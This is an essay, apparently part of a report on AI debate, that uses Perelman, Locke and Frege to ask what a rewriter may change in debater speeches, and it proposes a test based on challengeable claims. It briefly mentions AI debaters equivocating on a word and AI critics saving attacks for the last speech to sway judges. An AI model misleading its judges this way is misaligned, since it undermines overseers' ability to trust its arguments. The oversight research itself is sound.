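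Chaïm Perelman and Lucie Olbrechts-Tyteca, whose book *The New Rhetoric* revived the classical study of persuasion in the twentieth century, held that arguing means trying to win the agreement of particular people. University of Notre Dame Press's page on the book quotes their conclusion that argumentation is "in its entirety, relative to the audience to be influenced". If they are right, even a neutral rewrite of an argument addresses some audience.

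Plain style is therefore also a style, and it suits an audience that associates plainness with objectivity. Two findings support this. Some model judges were more likely to accept wrong answers that lacked expressions of certainty, and clinicians rated cancer trials as more rigorous when researchers had removed the spin from the abstracts.

*Linguistically Sound Arguments* (2002) explains that Perelman and Olbrechts-Tyteca also considered "presence" essential to argument. Presence is roughly how much something stands out in the audience's mind. A judge may have read that clause 15 covers ground-floor flats and that the tenant lives on the third floor, but fail to connect the two facts. Putting them next to each other adds no premise, but it may allow the judge to reach the right verdict.

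This tradition judges arguments by the standard of a "universal audience", which a speaker might imagine as all reasonable and competent people, so a trick that succeeds with a particular audience is not necessarily a good argument. A rewriter could write for the universal audience instead of the actual judge. But that audience is never fixed, so two rewriters could imagine it differently. Even then, a debater in training would still learn to persuade the judge who gives the reward.

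### Locke and the ideal of formal proof

The English philosopher John Locke was much more critical of persuasion. In a 1690 essay, excerpted in *Selections from An Essay concerning Human Understanding, Book 3*, he wrote that "all the art of rhetoric, besides order and clearness" serves to suggest wrong ideas, stir up emotions and mislead judgement. He objected to ornament in writing meant to inform, though he accepted it in writing meant to please.

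Order and clearness depend on who is reading, so by exempting them from his attack on rhetoric, Locke conceded much of Perelman and Olbrechts-Tyteca's position. He also ended the attack by comparing eloquence to a beautiful woman. This shows how hard it is to write without figures of speech, even for someone who condemns them, but it does not make his criticism wrong.

Locke also thought it dishonest to use one word for different ideas in the same argument, like a merchant who calls eight "seven" or "nine" whenever it suits him. This complaint is more useful for debate. The debater who switched between two meanings of "displacement" did this in short, unemotional sentences. Locke's remedy was to define words before arguing. He also complained that disputes reward whoever has the last word, an advantage AI critics later used when they saved their attacks for the final speech.

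Formal proof takes clarity as far as it can go. Frege wanted a chain of inferences with no gaps, so that no assumption could slip in unnoticed. He used essentially one rule of inference, which derives "A" from "if B, then A" and "B". Such a proof has no tone, and a program can check it symbol by symbol. Frege compared his notation to a microscope, which is better than the eye for certain scientific purposes but useless for others.

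Most debates fall outside those purposes. A checker can confirm that a conclusion follows from the premises, but not that the premises are true or that the symbols match the original words. For example, one person might translate clause 15 as "if the flat is on the ground floor, the tenant may keep a pet", and another as "the tenant may keep a pet only if the flat is on the ground floor". Only the second forbids a pet on the third floor without help from clause 14. Perelman and Olbrechts-Tyteca similarly objected that logicians are free to choose their symbols. Choosing between translations requires arguments in ordinary language, where presentation can influence the judge again.

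### A working test

Developers do not need a complete theory of meaning to decide what a rewriter may change. A workable test is that presentation is whatever can change without altering which claims a competent opponent could challenge. If K(x) is the set of claims in a speech x that such an opponent could challenge, a change T affects only presentation when

K(T(x)) = K(x).

| Change | Claim affected | Result |
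|---|---|---|
| Remove bold type from a heading | None | Presentation |
| Swap two independent reasons | None | Presentation |
| Replace "but" with "and" | That the third floor might rule out a dog | Content |
| Replace "regime" with "government" | That the government is illegitimate | Content |
| Delete "probably" | How likely the conclusion is | Content |

The test is stricter than Frege's. It counts "but" as content, because an opponent could object that the floor has nothing to do with the question. The rewriter doesn't have to keep every loaded word, but should ask the debater to state the hint as a claim or give it up, instead of deleting it silently.

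To apply the test, a developer could give both versions to several capable opponents and compare their objections. An objection that makes sense for only one version would show that the content had changed. Since the same opponent may raise different objections each time, the developer would also need to measure how much the objections vary when the speech stays the same.

The test works poorly on hints that a debater can deny. If an opponent replies that a 90% survival rate is below average, the debater can answer that nobody claimed otherwise. Asking the debater to confirm or reject the comparison would settle this, but only if someone notices the hint.

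The test also assumes that the opponent has enough room to reply. Repeating a claim ten times in different words adds nothing new to challenge, so the repetition counts as presentation under the test. But under a word limit, the opponent may spend the whole reply answering what look like different claims and never reach the real flaw. The test also can't detect a fact that is missing from both versions.

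A change can pass the test and still hurt the honest side. A clear explanation and a confusing one may contain the same claims, and an expert opponent could challenge both equally well, but a weak judge may understand only the clear one. A rewriter can therefore use the test to identify what counts as presentation, but not to decide whether it is safe to remove.

Finally, the test needs someone competent to apply it. Several people could list the possible objections on a familiar question such as the lease, but on a new scientific claim, perhaps only the debaters know which "roughly" is a harmless habit of speech and which marks the point where the proof fails. If the opponents used for the test are copies of the debater, they may all overlook the same word.
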